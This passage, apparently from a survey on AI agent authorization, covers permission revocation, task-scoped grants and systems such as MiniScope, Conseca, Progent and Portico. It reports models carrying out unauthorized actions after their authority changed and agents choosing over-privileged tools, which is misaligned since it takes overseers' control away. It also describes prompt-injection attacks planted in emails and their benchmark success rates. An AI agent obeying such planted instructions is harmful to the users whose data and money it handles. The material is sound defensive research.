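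When several delegations are withdrawn at once, calculating the effect of each withdrawal separately can miss agents that should lose their authority. For example, if the head of finance withdraws both the invoice agent's and the purchasing agent's delegations to the checker, the checker and translator lose all their authority. But neither withdrawal alone would disconnect the checker, so software that calculates each effect against the original network and adds the results would revoke nobody. Liu and colleagues tried this method on nearly 40,000 combinations of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Calculating the joint effect avoids the error, as does updating the network after each withdrawal.

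The researchers also ran 25 test cases built with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid parent, VERA kept the agent and a cascade revoked it, which follows from how the two methods work. Thirteen of the 25 cases contained an agent with several parents, which is more informative, but the researchers designed the workflows themselves, so real systems may differ.

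VERA assumes that any one parent can authorize a shared agent. If a payment needs approval from both finance and purchasing, withdrawing either approval should stop the payment, and this rule requires a different formula. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other software, so the translator's company can act on a revocation only after learning of it.

The checker may also be partway through a job for the invoice agent when it loses that delegation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, require the system to record that the job now depends on the purchasing agent's authority. The system may do this only if that authority is sufficient on its own. Without this step, the checker could keep using the withdrawn permission because it is still a valid agent.

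### Operations a service has already accepted

Suppose that at 09:50 the invoice agent schedules ten payment drafts to be created at 18:00. At 10:00 the head of finance revokes the grant, cancels the agent's token and stops its program. The payment queue has already accepted the request, so it may still create the drafts at 18:00.

Cancelling the task may not stop all the work, because cancellation under MCP is a request, and an acknowledgement doesn't prove that everything has ended. Zhu and Wang argue that the service carrying out the operation needs a "fence", a check at the moment of execution that rejects anything depending on the withdrawn grant. With a fence, the payment queue would check the ten drafts again at 18:00 and refuse to create them.

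Zhu and Wang tested this in a small simulation that used no outside services. A scheduled operation still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew the authorization but added no fence. The operation did not take effect in two runs with a fence, or in two others that tested a restart and an outdated process. The simulation demonstrates how the mechanism works, but it does not measure how often operations still take effect after a revocation in real products.

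Confirming that everything has stopped is harder when several services are involved. While a payment request is in transit from the agent's scheduler to the payment queue, both may report that they have no pending work. Zhu and Wang's system therefore matches each message sent with one received. It reports that the revocation is complete, that some work is still active, or that the outcome is unknown, and it never treats a timeout as success. The system can't confirm that an operation has stopped if the outside service offers no way to block it or check its status and the operation has no known expiry.

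Revoking read access doesn't remove information the agent has already read. If an agent loses access to a company's ledger, it can't read new entries, but last week's figures may remain in its working context, in a summary file or with a sub-agent. The company can delete or restrict copies on its own systems, but not a copy that the agent emailed to an outside auditor. If the agent read a password or API key, the company also has to replace that credential.

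### Shared limits and unknown outcomes

A valid credential may not be enough to authorize a call, because whether the call should be allowed can depend on what other agents have already done. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the job to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each sub-agent's permission is a subset of its parent's, and each obeys its own limit, but together they can buy two items.

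They need a shared count of what remains. Reading the count and then updating it in a separate step isn't safe, because both sub-agents could read "one left" before either records a purchase. The system has to check the count and reserve the item in one indivisible step. Let L be the limit, U the amount used, R the amount reserved and q the amount requested:

reserve q if U + R + q ≤ L

For the first sub-agent, 0 + 0 + 1 ≤ 1, so the system reserves the item. For the second, 0 + 1 + 1 is more than 1, so the system refuses the request. The same method could limit the invoice agent's total daily payments, which a £5,000 limit on each draft doesn't do.

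Suppose the first sub-agent sends its order and the connection times out. The shop may have accepted the order even though its reply never arrived, or it may never have received the order. If the company then revokes the grant, the sub-agent can't retry, but nobody knows yet whether the company has bought the item. To find out, someone has to ask the shop or find a record of the order.

The reservation should stay in place until then. Releasing it could let another agent buy a second item, though keeping it indefinitely might block a purchase the company still needs.

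If the grant is still valid, the sub-agent can retry safely by sending the same identifier with each attempt, provided the shop uses it to detect duplicates. An ordinary program can resend the identical request, but an agent may respond to the timeout by splitting the order or using another tool, and the new request may not carry the old identifier. The shared count still prevents a second purchase, as long as every purchasing tool checks it. If a duplicate does get through, a refund can correct it, but an agent can't take back confidential data it has sent to the wrong person.

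### Whether users can withdraw permissions

All of this assumes that the user can revoke a permission. Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed in 2026, including AC4A and MiniScope, clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it. Two of the six, including the 2025 version of MiniScope, allowed changes only between sessions, which is little help if an agent misbehaves during a long session. Another two of the 21 updated their rules from the user's decisions but gave the user no way to prevent or undo those updates.

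Commercial products generally did better. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. Where a product let them grant a permission, they had the agent use it, then revoked it and repeated the task to see whether the agent still had access. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permissions to set.

The exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. After a user let it read or delete files in a folder, the app offered no way to withdraw that access. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had access when the researchers reopened it. As far as they could determine, a user could end the access permanently only by uninstalling the app or, if the operating system allowed it, by revoking the permission there. These findings describe Cowork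 in early June, and such products change quickly.

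## Permissions issued for a single task

A standing grant is hard to revoke partly because it has time to spread into tokens, sub-agents and queued work. A system can instead derive permissions from the task, issue them when the task starts and end them when it finishes. If a clerk asks the invoice agent whether the company has already paid invoice 881, the agent needs to read the invoice, the ledger and the payment queue for a few minutes. It doesn't need permission to draft payments or send mail. Because the grant ends with the task, nobody has to guess an expiry date.

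The hard part is turning the clerk's sentence into a list of permissions. Some research systems calculate the list from the agent's plan, some have a language model write it, and others have a developer write it in advance.

### MiniScope: the smallest set for a plan

MiniScope, which keeps a user's credentials away from the agent (see Section 10), also chooses which permissions to request. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope then weights each OAuth scope by the number of operations it allows and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call.

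Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a poor result, because several scopes may allow the same call. Zhu and colleagues found that this was true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. Suppose a simpler calendar has three scopes, and the agent plans to read one event and then read the calendar's settings:

| Scope | What it allows | Cost | Reads an event | Reads settings |
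|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (E) | Read, create, change and delete events | 4 | Yes | No |
| Read-only (R) | Six ways of reading the calendar | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Full (F) | All 12 operations | 12 | Yes | Yes |

The narrowest scope for reading the event is Events, and the narrowest for reading the settings is Read-only. Together they cost 10 and let the agent delete events. MiniScope considers both calls at once by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each x is 1 if MiniScope requests that scope and 0 if it doesn't:

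minimise 4x<sub>E</sub> + 6x<sub>R</sub> + 12x<sub>F</sub>

x<sub>E</sub> + x<sub>R</sub> + x<sub>F</sub> ≥ 1 (some scope must allow reading the event)

x<sub>R</sub> + x<sub>F</sub> ≥ 1 (some scope must allow reading the settings)

The answer is to request Read-only alone, at a cost of 6.

The result depends on how the developer assigns weights. If the plan only reads the event, the lowest-weight scope is Events, which also allows deletion. A developer could prevent this by giving deletion a higher weight, and Zhu and colleagues leave that choice open. Adding up the weights counts an operation twice when two scopes share it, so with enough overlap the solver could choose one broad scope over two narrower ones that allow less in total. Xu points out that the paper doesn't discuss whether there is always a single best answer.

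MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow it once, for the session or always, and "always" creates a standing grant. For later tasks, the solver treats existing grants as already chosen and finds the smallest addition to them.

The researchers compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes themselves, using requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of scopes for 70–83% of requests, while two open models did so for 20–34%. Most of the three commercial models' errors gave the agent too much access. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

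The solver also found excess permissions in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, although 32 would have been enough for its tools. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, even though ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only.

MiniScope guarantees that the agent makes no call outside the scopes the user has granted, but the tests didn't measure how many attacks this stops. In one example, an email contains an instruction for the agent to delete it after replying. Deletion needs a broader scope, so MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse. If an earlier grant already covers deletion, the agent can delete the email without a prompt. MiniScope also can't stop an agent that is allowed to send email from sending it to the wrong person.

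### Conseca: a policy from trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google research system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts, such as the user's name, email addresses and file names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there can't influence the policy. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy.

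In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only as Alice, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting mail. Each rule includes a reason that a person can check.

The rules can still contain mistakes. As printed, the recipient rule requires only that the address contain `@work.com`, so it would also accept an address ending in `@work.com.attacker.example`. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language to avoid such problems.

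They tested a prototype on 20 file and email tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model, and ran each task five times:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca prevented the agent from completing two of 14 tasks. In some cases, it blocked a step that wasn't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way to do the task.

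The evidence on security is much weaker because it comes from a single planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The comparison also favours Conseca because both fixed policies were extreme. Every task required the agent to change something, so a policy that blocked all changes was bound to score zero. A carefully written fixed policy might have done much better.

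The policy model has no access to untrusted text, so if a user says "do what my manager's email asks", it has to write the policy without seeing the email. The policy can forbid too much, or allow so much that it also permits a planted instruction. Conseca also checks actions one at a time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent could achieve a malicious goal through a series of actions that each look harmless.

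### Progent: approval to widen a policy

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write an initial policy from the user's request. The policy consists of rules about tools and their arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The policy can change during the task, because the model can propose a different one after a tool returns new information.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from a particular sender:

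| What the agent learns | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Allow reading mail and posting to Slack | Wider, so it needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow posting only to "alice" | Narrower, so it takes effect automatically |
| One of the recent emails says to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow sending email | Wider, so it needs approval |

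A program called an SMT solver, which can settle certain logical questions exactly, decides whether a change makes the policy wider. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Replacing "alice" with "bob" therefore counts as widening, even though the number of permitted recipients stays the same. The model that proposes the change can't override the solver, so a planted instruction can't widen the policy without approval. But the useful change in the first row and the malicious change in the last row both come from an email, and the approver has to tell them apart.

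The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

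On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with automatic approval. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

In the setting that produced the 1.0% result, the approver accepted everything, so Progent's approval rule didn't contribute to it. The result mainly shows that GPT-4o wrote fairly tight policies and that ordinary software enforced them. The 0% result depends on the assumption that a reviewer would never allow unrestricted money transfers or add an attacker's address, and many real users are less careful (see Section 7). However, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so a reviewer would have more time for each.

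Newer models resist more attacks on their own, so Progent has fewer to prevent. Without Progent, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, compared with 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks that specifically told the policy model to allow more, which raised the success rate only slightly.

### Ending a permission with its purpose

A permission issued for a task can still last too long if the agent needs it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* describes Portico, a coding system that ends each temporary grant when the reason for it ends. A developer writes a contract that lists the files the agent may use from the start, the files it may request later, and the events that end each grant.

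In one task, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests, then asks for a second source file, which the contract allows it to request. Portico gives it a temporary handle for reading and changing the second file. When the tests pass, Portico cancels the handle, and any later attempt to use it fails.

The researchers compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the point at which Portico ends the grant. Portico refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten. This result follows from the two designs, so it confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions.

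The cost is easier to see in 37 coding tasks, which a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempted five times each:

| Permissions | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list for all tasks | 97% | 92% |
| Portico, with only the starting permissions | 21% | 100% |
| Portico, with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |

Agents completed 180 of the 185 runs with the fixed list and 161 with Portico and temporary grants. The middle row shows why a task grant must be expandable, since most of these tasks required a file outside the starting set. The perfect scores for staying within the contract are less informative because Portico enforced the same contract that the researchers used for scoring.

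In a smaller test on real software projects, Portico completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that kept its grants completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and the agent didn't always ask for a new one. Writing contracts could take a lot of time for someone who gives an agent many different tasks, but the researchers didn't measure how long each one takes.

Deployed products have not always kept an approval tied to its purpose. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product carried out an action that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed.

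Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five models would respect changes to their authority. The GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions when they were told of the change in time. Without timely notice, all five mostly went ahead with unauthorized actions, even when they could have looked up the change. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes that the service check for a current grant at the moment it makes a change.

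### Choosing a plan that needs less

Different plans for the same task can need different permissions (see Section 1), so even the smallest set of permissions for one plan can be more than the task requires. Suppose a clerk asks what the company paid each supplier last year. The invoice agent could get the same totals by reading the ledger and adding up the payments itself, or by uploading the ledger to an outside analysis service.

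If the agent submits the second plan to MiniScope, the solver correctly finds that the plan needs permission to read the ledger and to upload data. The user then sees a request for the smallest set of permissions this plan needs, but no sign that another plan would keep the ledger inside the company.

Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent should therefore compare plans before asking for permissions. Let Π<sub>q</sub>(g) be the plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q. The agent should look for a plan π in that set such that:

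A(π) ⊆ G

A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires, and G is the set already granted. For the invoice agent, G contains the six permissions from Section 1. The first plan meets the condition because G includes reading the ledger, but the second fails because it requires uploading data to an outside service, which G doesn't include. If no good-enough plan stays within G, the agent can ask for a wider grant or offer a more limited result.

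The quality threshold matters because doing nothing requires no permissions. If G is very broad, the condition rules out few plans. Zhou and Zhang would then compare the remaining plans by the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each requires. Sometimes neither of two plans is clearly better, for example when one reads more private files and the other sends a few of them to an outside company.

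Agents often choose tools with more privileges than they need (see Section 1). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. The paper proposes that agents consider privilege while planning.

An agent often has to explore before it can compare plans. For instance, it may have to check whether the ledger contains the supplier names it needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting the agent limited access for exploration, then having it separately request any further access its chosen plan requires.

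### Should intent replace the list?

Security vendors often argue that static permission lists are obsolete for agents and that the user's intent should decide each action. The main reason, given in Scalekit's *How to Implement Least Privilege for AI Agent Tool Calls*, is that users consent to OAuth scopes before the agent has decided what to do, sometimes days before. Scalekit sells authentication software, but some academic researchers agree about the problem. Zhang, Su and colleagues write in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) that fixed, handwritten policies quickly become inadequate because an agent's plans change as it works.

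A fixed list describes a single task poorly. The invoice agent has six permissions but needs only three to check whether the company has paid an invoice. Task-based permissions can be very precise. Sharma and colleagues, who criticised OAuth's fixed scopes for payments (see Section 3), built a system that authorizes only the operations a request implies. In the AgentDojo benchmark, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

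A user can intend something they have no right to do. A clerk who isn't authorized to release payments might want the agent to release one before a deadline. Correctly inferring what the clerk wants doesn't tell the agent whether the company allows it. Someone has to decide that in advance, and an access control list records the decision.

Software also has to infer the user's intent from a sentence, usually with a language model, and the sentence may be vague. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may lead the system to grant more than the user meant. Conseca and Progent both treat the user's request as trusted, but a clerk who pastes a supplier's email into the request may also paste in a planted instruction. Even without an attack, the commercial models in MiniScope's tests failed to find the smallest set of permissions for 17–30%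 of requests.

A fixed outer limit with task grants inside it is probably the better design. This is the intersection rule from Section 2, with the task replacing the role. If the model wrongly adds "release payments" to the grant for checking an invoice, the outer limit removes it because that permission isn't among the agent's six. The outer limit wouldn't remove a wrongly added "send mail", though, because the agent needs that permission for other tasks. The outer limit therefore has to be narrow too, and the reviews in Section 9 are still necessary.

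Many proposals for adaptive permissions include a fixed part. Scalekit recommends keeping a versioned list of the minimum scope each agent action needs. Zhang, Su and colleagues create a temporary agent for each task and discard it afterward, but surround it with a firewall whose rules are fixed. Progent lets a company write general rules that no task policy can override. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* sets maximum permissions for each role and uses a classifier to choose permissions within that limit for each task. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) treats managed identities and narrow roles as basic protection for agents that choose their own steps.

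*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which the user's stated intent can reduce what the agent's credentials allow but never expand it. Misreading that intent could block useful work or leave an unneeded permission in place, but it couldn't give the agent new permissions.

A system can add a limit for the whole task, between the company's rules and the individual step. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts the most permissions a coding task should need. It does this before the agent has read any project files or tool results. Other software validates the prediction and turns it into a limit on the agent and its sub-agents. An instruction planted in the project therefore comes too late to raise the limit.

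### Harm within the permissions

Even a perfectly narrow grant can allow a harmful action. To pay an invoice, the agent must be able to draft a payment, and the permission doesn't show whether the invoice is genuine. Limiting the grant to one supplier and one amount helps only if those details are correct. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's protection, such as when an attacker tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid choices. They also removed two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent to a different hotel. Preventing such harm requires either checking the facts, for example by comparing bank details with the supplier register, or using a reviewer (see Section 4).

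Permitted actions can also combine to leak data (see Section 9). Suppose a supplier asks what the company paid it last year. The agent has to read the ledger and send an email, so even a grant for this single task includes both permissions. If a planted instruction leads the agent to include the company's payments to a competitor in its reply, the ledger will still allow the read, and the mail system will still allow the message because it goes to the right supplier. Noyan's design can ban dangerous combinations of permissions, but banning this one would also prevent the legitimate reply.

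Information-flow control tracks data after the agent has read it. Fides, one such system, labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and carries the labels through the agent's work. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request, and a separate part of the system processes untrusted data. An interpreter tracks which earlier values each new value depends on, and checks the rules before every tool call.

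If each payment in the ledger were labelled with its supplier, such a system could let the agent send a supplier the records of its own payments but not a competitor's. The labels would still apply after the agent copied the figures into a summary. But if the agent summarised the whole ledger, the summary would carry every supplier's label, and the system would refuse to send it to any of them.

These systems take more work to adopt than a permission check. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how well it completes tasks, while Fides needs someone to label the data sources in advance.

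Permissions issued for a single task need rules for exceptions. An outside auditor may need totals that the agent calculated from confidential entries, so someone must be able to approve releasing the totals. Zhou and Zhang point out that limiting the answer to "yes" or "no" doesn't make this decision safe, because a single "yes" can release a confidential document. The system still has to check whether the person or program that answered had permission to approve the release.
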